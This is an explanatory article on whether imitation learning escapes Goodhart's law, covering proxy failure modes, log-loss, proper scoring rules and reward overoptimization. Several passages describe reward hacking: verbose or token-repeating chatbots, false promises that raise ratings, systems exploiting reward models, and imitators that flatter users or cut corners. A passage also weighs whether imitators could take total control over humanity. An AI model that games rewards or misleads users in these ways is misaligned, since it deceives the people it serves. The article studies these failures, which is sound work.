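# Does copying human behavior avoid Goodhart's law?

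## What is the argument that imitation avoids Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote, in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down when an authority uses it for control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of school tests. Scores indicate ability fairly well, but they become less accurate the more teachers "teach to the test".

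Goodhart's law matters for AI because engineers often train a system to increase a number they have chosen. In imitation learning, they instead record what people do in many situations and train the system to do the same. Several AI safety researchers have argued that such a system escapes the law, or at least its worst effects, because its training doesn't push any measure to an extreme.

### Proxies under pressure

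A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. A language model is a policy. The situation is the text so far, and the actions are the possible next words or word fragments.

In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function that scores a policy's behavior, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the score. The reward function rarely captures everything the engineers want, so *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as a proxy, a measurable quantity U that stands in for the true goal V. On the usual account, U and V rise together early in training, but past some point V falls while U keeps rising. The paper reports that this happens with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of U and V.

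Developers commonly train chatbots against a reward model, a learned function that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models that learned to give long, confident-sounding answers, which scored well without being more helpful. It also describes models that repeated rare word fragments because a quirk in the reward model's training had given those fragments high scores.

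The amount of damage depends partly on optimization pressure, which is how far a procedure shifts behavior from a starting distribution toward higher values of some score. It also depends on the error, which is the gap between the proxy U and the goal V. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results on how the two interact. If very large values of V are more common than very large errors, selecting outcomes with a high U keeps raising the expected value of V. As large errors become relatively more common, this benefit shrinks toward zero. In the worst case, which the paper calls strong Goodhart, selecting more strongly for high U lowers the expected value of V.

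### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as occurring when the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapses under optimization. It distinguishes four mechanisms, which Garrabrant first proposed in 2017. In its basic model, a regulator cannot act on the goal V directly, so the regulator allows only states of the world in which the proxy U reaches a threshold c.

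Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If U equals V plus random error, a regulator who selects for high U gets partly high V and partly lucky error, so V is lower than U on average. Garrabrant's example is basketball, where height helps. The best player at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play worse than him. Suppose that V and the error are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same spread. A candidate with U = 2 then has an expected V of 1, so selecting for high U still raises V, but only half as much as it raises U.

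Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches values of U so unusual that the old relationship with V no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m), needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet, so he would have struggled to play basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant trace such failures to two sources. The regulator's model may fit only the narrow range of cases seen so far, or the world or the measuring instrument may behave differently at the extreme. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in any wind stronger than its design allows.

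Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. For example, someone notices that good basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to become taller. Height and skill are correlated, but practice improves skill without increasing height. A teacher who raises the marks in a grade book makes a cruder version of the same mistake, because changing the marks doesn't change how much students have learned.

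Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. If scouts select by height, aspiring professionals have a reason to lie about theirs. Manheim and Garrabrant also put the "cobra effect" in this category. The name comes from a supposed episode in colonial India, in which the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and some people bred the snakes to collect it.

Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects can arise from selection alone. A causal effect needs someone to act on the proxy or its causes, and an adversarial effect needs a second party.

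### The argument in steps

The demonstrator is the person or group whose recorded actions form the training data, and p is the demonstrator's policy. An imitator, q, is a policy trained only to predict those actions, and it acts by sampling from its predictions. The simplest method is behavior cloning, which the post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* defines as training a policy to maximize likelihood over human demonstrations. This means adjusting the policy to give the actions people took as much probability as possible. The post also describes prompting GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to act like an agent as essentially behavior cloning, with all the demonstration-like text in the training set as the demonstrations.

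Suppose a company records how a clerk answers complaints about late parcels. She refunds the postage 70% of the time, asks for more details 25% of the time and refuses 5% of the time. A good imitator does each of these at about the same rate, so the average customer satisfaction rating stays about the same. If the company instead trains a policy on the ratings, and refunds earn the best ratings, the policy shifts toward refunding everyone. If a refund plus a false promise of compensation earns an even better rating, and the algorithm happens to try it, the policy shifts toward making that promise, although the clerk never did. Behavior cloning gives the false promise almost no probability, because the data contain no instance of it and training doesn't use the ratings.

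Generalized, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A Goodhart effect occurs only when something optimizes a proxy.
2. Engineers train an imitator only to match the demonstrator's actions.
3. A policy that matches the demonstrator's actions, and that runs by plain sampling, keeps every proxy in the range it has when the demonstrator acts.
4. So imitation pushes no proxy out of its ordinary range, and no Goodhart effect arises.

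Premise 1 is close to true by definition, given how Manheim and Garrabrant use the term. But the optimizer is not always the developer. In adversarial cases it is someone else, and the developer's choice of training method does not constrain that person.

Many systems depart from the procedure in premise 2. Developers of today's leading language models begin with imitation and then train the result further on rewards. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes this as reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from a purely predictive base policy.

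The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The match has to hold in new situations as well as in recorded ones. People also have to leave the outputs alone, since generating a hundred answers and keeping the one with the highest score reintroduces a form of selection. An algorithm can only improve a match that it measures, so imitation still involves optimizing a measured quantity. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that a trained system does not fully satisfy its learning objective, and that the objective is at best a proxy for what people wanted. Both points are about training in general, so they apply to imitation too.

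### Where the argument comes from

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an early and unusually plain statement of the argument in *Against mimicry*, although he is a critic of the approach. He discusses a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do next in the current situation and then does it. For him, its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". A copycat will not carry out an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. He finds this way of ruling out disasters exceptionally simple, robust and easy to understand.

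Christiano also responds to some quick objections. One is that a person is never in the AI's situation, with its sensors and controls. He answers that the user can operate the machine by remote control, which gives the human's outputs the same format as the AI's, and the AI can learn to predict those outputs from its own sensor readings. Another objection is that people are bad at many of the jobs machines do. He suggests imitating a person who already has help from a simpler AI. The simpler AI handles basic movements, the person strings them together, and a new system learns from the combination. A third objection is that prediction is a roundabout way of solving problems. He replies that a predictor can use ordinary planning algorithms, since they may help predict what plan a human will follow.

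Christiano still rejects the copycat. Machines and people have different abilities, so most realistic systems cannot reproduce human performance exactly in any rich domain, and the nearest available imitation may be a bad one. His example is a robot that copies a person's failures at stacking blocks more easily than the successes. The guarantee therefore does not hold for the systems people can build. Christiano considers it sensible to fall back on maximization, for instance by maximizing a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behavior. That score is a proxy, so a policy that maximizes it is vulnerable to all the problems described above. He acknowledges that maximization has problems, so he thinks it is worth spending time trying to fix direct imitation.

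The next version of the argument compares approaches to AI safety. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, starts from the fact that attackers can fool all contemporary machine learning systems with suitably chosen inputs. Many plans for making AI safe use a helper system, such as a reward model, to train or check a main system. If the main system can fool the helper, the plan fails. The essay rates five approaches by how well the main system could exploit its helper and how strongly its training would encourage it to do so. The essay describes these ratings as subjective.

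| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit the helper | Risk of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI systems help people to judge an AI's work) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification (an imitator answers harder questions by consulting copies of itself) | High | Low | Medium |
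| Auditing tools (tests and inspection of a model's internals) | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation and reward-model training have the same rating for ability, so they differ in risk only because of incentive. Training with a reward model rewards a system partly for exploiting that model. In imitation learning, according to the FAR.AI writers, the pressure is "simply to match the empirical distribution of a demonstration dataset". The closest thing to reward hacking they find is overfitting, in which a system fits the particular examples in its data too closely, and they consider this relatively benign. They caution that a system might still develop an objective of its own during training, and that imitation "maxes out at around human performance".

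The table records informed opinion about one hazard, the exploitation of a helper, and contains no measurements. It also has no column for regressional error or for a policy that changes a proxy without changing the goal. It therefore does not support a general claim about Goodhart's law.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), published in *AI Magazine*, is the most developed defense of imitation. Cohen and Hutter ask whether an advanced system that learns to imitate people would gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. They first argue that no human has ever gained such control, and that very few humans who did would accept extinction. A system that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any person and easy to tell apart from the original, whereas an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate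 well. They conclude that anyone who predicts that such a system would cause or allow extinction should give a rigorous argument for every step, and they rebut six attempts to do so.

One objection to the first ground is that no human has ever had the means to take total control, so the historical record contains nobody who could have done it and declined. An imitator with greater powers than any person would be in a situation its data do not cover. The second ground is stronger because it concerns what people would want rather than what they have been able to do. Both grounds depend on the system still resembling a human in circumstances no human has met. The essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* supports the general approach but disagrees with Cohen and Hutter on this point. It says that imitation with massive neural networks is probably not safe by default, and claims only that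 some safe imitation algorithm should exist.

Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, most Goodhart effects would remain possible. An imitator could flatter its users, cut corners on a safety inspection or pad a report to meet a word count without threatening human survival. People do these things, so a faithful imitator would too.

### How strong a claim?

Writers on imitation slide between three claims of different strength, and evidence against one of them often leaves another untouched.

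The boldest version is the no-proxy claim, that training an imitator optimizes no proxy. If that were true, premise 1 would be enough to show that imitation avoids Goodhart's law during training. But a single clear case of a proxy would refute the claim, and overfitting looks like such a case. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* likens Goodhart's law to overfitting, with performance on the training set as the measure and performance in new situations as the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant also list errors from limited data among the extremal Goodhart effects in machine learning. So the failure that the FAR.AI writers set aside as mild is already a small Goodhart effect within imitation learning.

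The harmless-optimum claim is that training does push some score upward, but the highest possible score is safe. One expects trouble at the highest values of an ordinary proxy U, whereas the best possible imitator behaves exactly like the demonstrator. If q equals p in every situation, and the two policies face the same situations, then the average of any quantity, including U and V, is the same under both. Cohen and Hutter rely on this reasoning when they write that "powerful forces of optimization" are seeking a target that is existentially safe, namely indistinguishability from humans. "Harmless" here means no worse than the demonstrator, who may be careless or malicious. The claim also assumes a perfect match, so it does not answer Christiano's objection, which concerns the imperfect matches that real training produces.

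The most modest of the three claims is that imitation suffers less from Goodhart's law than reward maximization does. The FAR.AI essay takes this position. The claim can be true even if both stronger claims are false. Likelihood might be a proxy, and real imitators might fall well short of their demonstrators, but reward-trained systems could still do worse. Someone who holds only this view can't say that imitation *avoids* Goodhart's law. That leaves open how much imitation reduces the damage, and whether the reduction justifies limiting performance to near human level.

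## What does training on log-loss reward, and where does it stop?

The harmless-optimum claim depends on a mathematical fact about log-loss, the score that engineers usually minimize when they train an imitator. Log-loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the action the human took. A probability of 0.9 gives a log-loss of about 0.11 nats, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Behavior cloning minimizes the average log-loss over a dataset, which is the same as maximizing likelihood.

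### Why the minimum is an exact copy

Take a single situation. Let p(a) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a, and let q(a) be the probability that the imitator gives it. The expected log-loss, summed over all actions, is

L(q) = Σ p(a) × [−ln q(a)].

Since −ln q(a) equals −ln p(a) + ln[p(a)/q(a)], the sum splits into two parts:

L(q) = Σ p(a) × [−ln p(a)] + Σ p(a) × ln[p(a)/q(a)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

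The first part, H(p), is the demonstrator's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the demonstrator's choices are. It doesn't depend on q, so training cannot change it. The second part is the KL divergence, the expected extra log-loss from predicting with q when p generates the data.

The KL divergence is never negative. For every positive number x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = q(a)/p(a) and averaging over the demonstrator's actions shows that −KL(p‖q) is at most Σ q(a) − Σ p(a), which is at most zero because probabilities sum to one. L(q) is therefore at least H(p), and only an exact copy, with q(a) = p(a) for every action, reaches that minimum.

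Suppose a colleague of the parcel clerk refunds the postage 70% of the time, asks for more details 20% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, so p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). An imitator that copies these probabilities has an expected log-loss of about 0.80 nats, which is the entropy of her choices. A sharpened imitator with q = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has an expected log-loss of about 0.97 nats. Its loss is lower when she refunds, but its higher loss in the other 30% of cases outweighs this. The difference of 0.17 nats is the KL divergence.

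Most policies compute a number for each action and convert these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. A small training step on log-loss changes the number for action a, on average, in proportion to p(a) − q(a). For the sharpened imitator, this difference is −0.2 for refunding, +0.15 for asking and +0.05 for refusing, so training undoes the sharpening. When q equals p, the average change is zero for every action, so training stops there, even though the log-loss is still 0.80.

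Researchers who train large models interpret their losses this way. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) treats the loss as the entropy of the true data plus the KL divergence from the data to the model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) fits the measured losses with a constant plus two terms that shrink as the model and the dataset grow, and the constant "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes this minimum loss as "unattainable by any model". The constant is extrapolated from a fitted curve, so a developer cannot tell from a single loss figure how much of it comes from human unpredictability and how much from the model's error.

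The lowest achievable loss depends on the information available to the predictor. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, split the loss on text into the entropy of the next word fragment, given the preceding ones, and an expected KL divergence. A longer context can lower that entropy but never raise it. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, they estimated that the entropy that more context could still remove shrinks in proportion to n^−0.265, where n is the number of preceding fragments. Doubling the context therefore removes about 17% of that removable entropy. Their tests covered effective contexts of only a few tens of fragments, so the exponent may not hold for the much longer contexts of commercial models.

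### Proper and improper scoring rules

Log-loss belongs to a family of scores first developed by statisticians for weather forecasts. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier looked for a scoring method that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005 technical report; 2007 journal version) is the standard account of these scores. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known, and S(P, Q) is the expected score of forecast P when outcomes follow Q. If higher scores are better, the rule is proper when S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, so no forecast has a higher expected score than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q, so every other forecast has a lower expected score.

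The difference matters for imitation because a developer who trains with a rule that is proper but not strictly proper may not get a copy. The table applies four rules to the second clerk. The quadratic (Brier) penalty is the sum of the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened, with the action taken counted as 1 and the others as 0. Under the zero-one rule, a forecast earns a point if the action it gave the highest probability occurs, and the point is split when several actions tie. Under the linear rule, the score is the probability that the forecast gave to the action taken.

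| Imitator's probabilities | Log-loss (lower is better) | Quadratic penalty (lower is better) | Zero-one (higher is better) | Linear (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Sharpened: 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Always refund: 1, 0, 0 | Infinite | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Even: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Log-loss and the quadratic penalty are strictly proper, and the copy scores best on both. The zero-one rule is proper but not strictly proper, and under it the copy ties with a policy that always refunds. A developer who measures only how often the imitator's top guess is right therefore cannot tell the two apart.

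The linear rule is improper because copying scores 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, whereas putting all the probability on a refund scores 0.70. Training on this rule would produce a policy that never asks for details and never refuses, although every example in the data came from someone who does both. Gneiting and Raftery acknowledge that the rule is intuitively appealing and attribute the problem to overprediction of the most likely outcomes. They also cite a theorem by the statistician José-Miguel Bernardo about rules that use only the probability given to the actual outcome. Under some regularity conditions, every proper rule of this kind is a multiple of the logarithm plus a term that the forecast cannot affect. The logarithm in log-loss is therefore essential. If a developer replaced it with the plain probability, human behavior would no longer be the optimum, even though the training data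 would still be human demonstrations.

Strictly proper scoring rules all rank the same forecast best. But Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that two such rules may rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. The choice of rule therefore affects which errors an imperfect imitator makes. All these results also assume that the forecast doesn't influence the outcome.

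### Where reward maximization ends up

Suppose the company trains on customer ratings instead. If r(a) is the average rating after action a, the policy's expected reward is Σ q(a) × r(a). This formula does not include the demonstrator's probabilities. Moving probability from a lower-rated action to a higher-rated one always raises the total, so the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-rated action, or divides it among actions tied for the highest rating.

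For example, customers might rate refunds at 4 on average, requests for details at 3 and refusals at 1. The second clerk's expected rating is then 3.5, and always refunding would raise it to 4. Suppose she also makes a false promise of compensation in one letter out of 10,000, and customers rate those letters at 5. An exact imitator makes the false promise equally rarely, whereas the policy with the highest expected rating makes it in every letter. The rarity of the false promise among humans doesn't change which policy is optimal, although it may affect how long a training algorithm takes to find that policy.

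The linear scoring rule's expected value, Σ p(a) × q(a), is an expected reward in which each action's reward is its frequency among humans. Training on human data therefore doesn't by itself protect against extreme behavior. With log-loss, the gain from adding probability to an action shrinks as that action's probability grows, because the logarithm flattens out, whereas with an expected reward the gain stays the same.

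Log-loss training stops when the policy takes each action as often as people do, while reward training stops when no available action has a higher reward than the ones the policy already takes.

### Every quantity keeps its distribution

Log-loss is lowest when q equals p. Suppose that this holds in every situation, and that the imitator and the demonstrator face the same situations equally often. Let U be any quantity that depends on the situation and the action. The probability that U falls in a given range is the sum, over all pairs of situation and action that put it there, of the situation's frequency times the action's probability in that situation. Every term is the same for the imitator and the demonstrator, so U has the same distribution under both policies, including the same average, spread and most extreme values.

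The result extends to long sequences of actions. The probability of a whole history is the probability of the first situation, times the probability of the first action in that situation, times the probability of the second situation given what came before, and so on. If the policies match and the world responds to both in the same way, each factor is the same for both. Any quantity computed from the whole history, such as a month's total refunds or the longest run of refusals, therefore has the same distribution too.

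Nobody has to name U in advance, so an exact imitator also matches the demonstrator on quantities nobody thought of. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines the aim of imitation learning as performing about as well as the expert on a reward function that the learner never observes. The expert need not be skilled, so the target may be a poor performance.

The result also covers pairs of quantities. If U is a proxy and V is the true goal, their joint distribution, and therefore their correlation, is the same whether the demonstrator or an exact imitator acts, so a proxy that is misleading for the demonstrator is equally misleading for the imitator.

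An experiment in particle physics illustrates the point about unnamed quantities, although its data involve no human behavior. Amram, Faroughy and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation*, trained models of nine sizes to predict jets, which are narrow sprays of particles from proton collisions. The models predicted one particle at a time, much as a language model predicts words. The researchers then compared 50,000 generated jets with 50,000 real ones on five properties of the whole jet, including its mass and number of particles, that training did not use directly. Models with lower prediction loss matched the real distributions of these properties more closely. For the larger models, the remaining difference approached that between two samples of real jets. The experiment supports the expectation that predicting the parts well reproduces properties of the whole, but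 it tested only five properties, which physicists chose because they already knew them to be informative.

The guarantee disappears if the developer matches only selected features of human behavior. *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (jessicat, 2016, AI Alignment Forum) describes one such method, in which a person answers a question with a number and the system learns a bell curve with the right mean and variance. Suppose people answer 0 half the time and 100 half the time. The fitted curve has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50, so the system often gives numbers near 50, which no person gave, and sometimes negative ones. jessicat says it is unclear whether such selective matching is safe, but also notes that the sum of two proper scoring rules is proper. A developer can therefore supplement ordinary log-loss with a score for the features that matter most, and the exact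 copy remains the only optimum.

An imitator whose distribution of replies matches the clerk's makes false promises at the same rate per letter, but it makes more in total if it answers more letters. If the clerk answers 20 letters a day, she makes a false promise about once every 500 working days. If the imitator answers a million letters a day, it makes about 100 false promises a day.

### What the result requires

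The equal-distribution result is a theorem about exact copies. Whether it applies to a particular system depends on five conditions:

- Enough data. The derivation concerns expected log-loss, whereas a developer can only minimize the average over a finite dataset. The lowest average belongs to a policy that copies the recorded frequencies. If a situation appears only once, as most long passages of text do, that policy gives probability 1 to whatever the person happened to do. Its training loss can then fall below the demonstrator's entropy, although its loss on new data cannot, on average.
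- A model class that contains p. The system must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy. Foster and colleagues call this assumption realizability and adopt it for most of their analysis. Without it, even perfect training finds only the policy with the smallest KL divergence among those the system can represent.
- Successful training. A suitable policy may exist and the algorithm may still fail to find it. Cagnetta and colleagues attach the same proviso to their derivation, in which the KL term goes to zero only if training succeeds.
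- Sampling at run time. The imitator must choose each action with its predicted probability. If the developer makes it take the most probable action, the second clerk's imitator refunds every time. Many systems also have a "temperature" setting that sharpens the predictions. At a temperature of 0.5, the system squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which turns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into about (0.91, 0.07, 0.02).
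- Unchanged inputs. The imitator must face the same situations as the demonstrator, in the same proportions. Waghmare and Ziegel state a theorem that makes the limit precise. Minimizing a strictly proper score recovers the true probabilities only for situations that actually occur in the data. In any other situation, every prediction has the same expected log-loss, namely none, so the minimum leaves the imitator's behavior there completely open.

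The last condition also covers what the imitator can see. Suppose the clerk checks a tracking record before she answers. In half of the cases the carrier is at fault, and she always refunds. In the other half she refunds 40% of the time, so she refunds 70% overall. An imitator that sees only the customer's letter may be unable to tell the two kinds of case apart, and it then minimizes log-loss by refunding 70% of the time in both. The total number of refunds is unchanged, but half of them now go to customers whose carrier was not at fault, compared with 29% under the clerk. The imitator matches the clerk on every quantity that depends only on the letter and the reply, but not on this share, which also depends on the tracking record.

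Real systems meet these conditions only approximately, and how much the remaining errors matter is a separate question from where the optimum lies.

### When the demonstrator is a crowd

The formulas use a single p, but a language model's training text comes from an enormous number of writers, so the demonstrator's distribution is a mixture of theirs. Each writer's probability for an action is weighted by how likely that writer is to be the one in the present situation.

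Suppose clerk A wrote two-thirds of the letters in the records and refunds 90% of the time, while clerk B wrote the rest and refunds 30% of the time. An exact imitator that can't tell which clerk is writing minimizes log-loss with a refund rate of 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7, which matches the office as a whole but neither clerk. This average weights each clerk by how much they wrote, not by how well they did the job.

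Context changes the weights through Bayes' rule, which multiplies each author's share of the data by the probability that this author would have written the text so far. If A opens 80% of her letters with "Dear customer" and B opens 10% of his that way, the probability that a letter with this opening comes from A is 16/17, or about 94%. The best prediction for a refund rises to about 86%. After several more sentences in A's style, the mixture is almost the same as A alone.

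*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses the same rule in an algorithm that learns from a single demonstrator whose policy is unknown. The algorithm starts with a weight for each candidate policy. After each action the demonstrator takes, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the action. A language model doesn't have to keep an explicit list of authors or weights, because any predictor that reaches the minimum of expected log-loss must make the same predictions as the mixture.

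Memory therefore affects what an imitator of a crowd reproduces. In the two-clerk office, the chance that two consecutive letters by the same clerk both grant a refund is 2/3 × 0.81 + 1/3 × 0.09 = 0.57. An imitator that can see its first letter when it writes the second reproduces this figure, because a refund in the first letter makes it more likely that A is the author. An imitator that writes the second letter without seeing the first grants both refunds with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Its refund rate for single letters is still right, but two letters in a row get the same decision only 58% of the time, compared with 74% when one clerk writes both.

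For an imitator of many authors, "no worse than the demonstrator" means no worse than the mixture of authors that the context selects, which may be better or worse than the average author. If a prompt resembles the opening of a fraudulent email, the mixture is mostly people who write fraudulent emails, and an exact imitator continues the message as they would.

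## Which Goodhart effects disappear when nothing is selected?

Two of the four Goodhart effects, regressional and extremal, can arise from selection alone. An exact imitator that simply samples its outputs does no selection, so the argument for imitation should be strongest for these two effects.

### The best of 1,000

Suppose a company has 1,000 draft replies to choose from. Each draft has a true quality V and a measured quality U = V + X, where V and the error X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. U then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest U averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

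V and X have the same spread, so on average half of the winner's U, or about 2.3, is true quality. A company that treats the score as true quality will therefore overestimate the winner by about 2.3 on average. The winner is still far better than the average draft, whose quality is zero. If the company could select on V directly, the winner's quality would average 3.2.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula for independent normal variables. The share of any extra U that is real quality equals the variance of V divided by the sum of the variances of V and X. If the error X has three times the variance of V, that share is a quarter. The best of 1,000 then has an average U of 6.5 and an average V of 1.6, which is lower than before but still well above zero.

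Now suppose a clerk writes drafts like these and sends each one without comparing it with others. An exact imitator of this clerk averages 0 on both U and V. Its average score doesn't overstate its average quality, so the disappointment of 2.3 disappears, along with the gain of 2.3.

For a purely regressional case, Garrabrant advises picking the option with the highest proxy value anyway, because it is still the best bet. By this advice, plain sampling is a mistake. A company that also wants an accurate forecast can still select the top option, then either halve its score or score it again with a second measure whose error is independent.

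### When more selection stops helping

Garrabrant's advice is safe when errors are normal, but some errors have heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) explains that very large normal errors are so rare that a very high U usually combines a fairly high V with a fairly high error. If errors are heavy-tailed and V is not, a very high U is more likely to come from an enormous error and an ordinary V.

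Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider all options with U above a threshold and raise the threshold without limit. If the error is independent of V and has sufficiently heavier tails than V, the average V of these options approaches the average V of all options. If the error is independent of V and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average V of these options grows without limit.

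When errors are heavy-tailed, a high correlation between measure and goal gives little protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimate that with a correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

If the error is independent of V, selecting options whose U is above a threshold never makes the average V worse than picking at random, but it can if the error depends on V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero at every level of V but has its heaviest tail where V is lowest. Selecting for high U then favors very bad options, and the average V falls without limit as the threshold rises.

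| Error | Average V under ever stronger selection for U | Average V under plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of V, light-tailed | Keeps rising | Stays at the ordinary average |
| Independent of V, with much heavier tails than V | May rise at first, then returns to the ordinary average | Stays at the ordinary average |
| Heaviest tails where V is low | Can fall without limit | Stays at the ordinary average |

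Imitation gives up a lot of benefit when errors are independent and light-tailed, but only the benefit of moderate selection when they are independent and heavy-tailed. When errors are worst for bad options, imitation can prevent a disaster.

It is hard to tell which case applies to a real system. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked approximately normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. Its scores for random strings were harder to interpret. Kwa and colleagues also think real errors are probably not independent of quality, so their reassuring theorem may not apply.

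Gao and colleagues found more direct evidence of trouble when they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and optimized against smaller models trained to predict its scores. The large model's score first rose and then fell, although under their formula it could only have risen. They conclude that either the noise broke the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was present.

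### Does the regressional case deserve the name?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that "regressional Goodhart" isn't Goodhart's law. If a seven-foot player is better on average than one who is 6 feet 3 inches tall, height was a decent but imperfect measure of ability to begin with, and it hasn't "ceased to be a good measure" because it is no worse among very tall people. The post suggests reserving the term "Goodhart's law" for failures beyond the unavoidable loss from measuring something imperfectly.

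The strongest reply is that the correlation between U and V falls among the top scorers. In the model of the 1,000 drafts, it is 0.71 over all drafts, 0.38 in the top 10%, 0.30 in the top 1% and 0.25 in the top 0.1%. The post mentions this kind of decline but says Garrabrant probably did not have it in mind. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it as their test for Goodhart's law, and they call the normally distributed case "very weak" because the correlation approaches zero so slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case "benign" because V keeps rising even as the correlation disappears. Manheim and Garrabrant, however, consider the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four because no inexact measure can avoid it.

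If the regressional case counts as a Goodhart effect, imitation does avoid one, but in the normal model it does so by giving up a benefit. Otherwise, avoiding the regressional case isn't an advantage of imitation, and the argument for imitation has to rest on the other effects.

### When selection reaches a boundary

The case for imitation is better in Garrabrant's example of an extremal effect. U and V follow a normal distribution and are positively correlated, but only points inside a large circle around the origin are possible. Suppose the circle has a radius of 3 and that, without it, U and V would each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation would be 0.8. The average V at a given U would then be 0.8 × U without the circle. The circle changes this average only slightly at ordinary values of U, but a great deal when U is near 3 or −3.

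| U | Average V without the circle | Highest possible V inside the circle | Average V inside the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.83 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 2.24 | 1.44 |
| 2.5 | 2.00 | 1.66 | 1.28 |
| 2.9 | 2.32 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

Among 1,000 points, the one with the highest U typically has a U near 2.5 and a V of about 1.3. Among a million points, its U rises to about 2.9 and its V drops to about 0.6. With still more points, U approaches 3 and V approaches 0. The correlation between U and V over all possible points is still about 0.77, but it no longer helps, because the shape of the boundary determines which point has the highest U.

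An exact imitator draws points from inside the circle as often as the demonstrator does, so its average U and V are both zero. Like the demonstrator, it produces a point with a U above 2.9 only about once in a million draws, whereas strong selection for U would produce one every time. The imitator therefore almost always stays in the region where people observed the correlation.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with only three possible outputs:

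| Output | Probability under the original policy | True acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Under the original policy, the correlation between reward and acceptability is about 0.88, so the reward looks trustworthy. But a policy that maximizes the reward always produces C, which has an acceptability of 0.4. If the original policy is an exact imitator, sampling from it gives an average acceptability of 0.74. That is better than maximizing the reward but worse than always choosing A, which would give 0.9.

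The boundary need not be a physical limit. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the example of smiling faces, which ordinarily indicate happy people. In a world with far more lifeless copies of people than real ones, no one could judge happiness by counting smiles. The commenter doubts that independent noise is a good model of such failures. The post's writers reply that they assumed independence to study the regressional case, and that earlier work had already formalized the extremal case.

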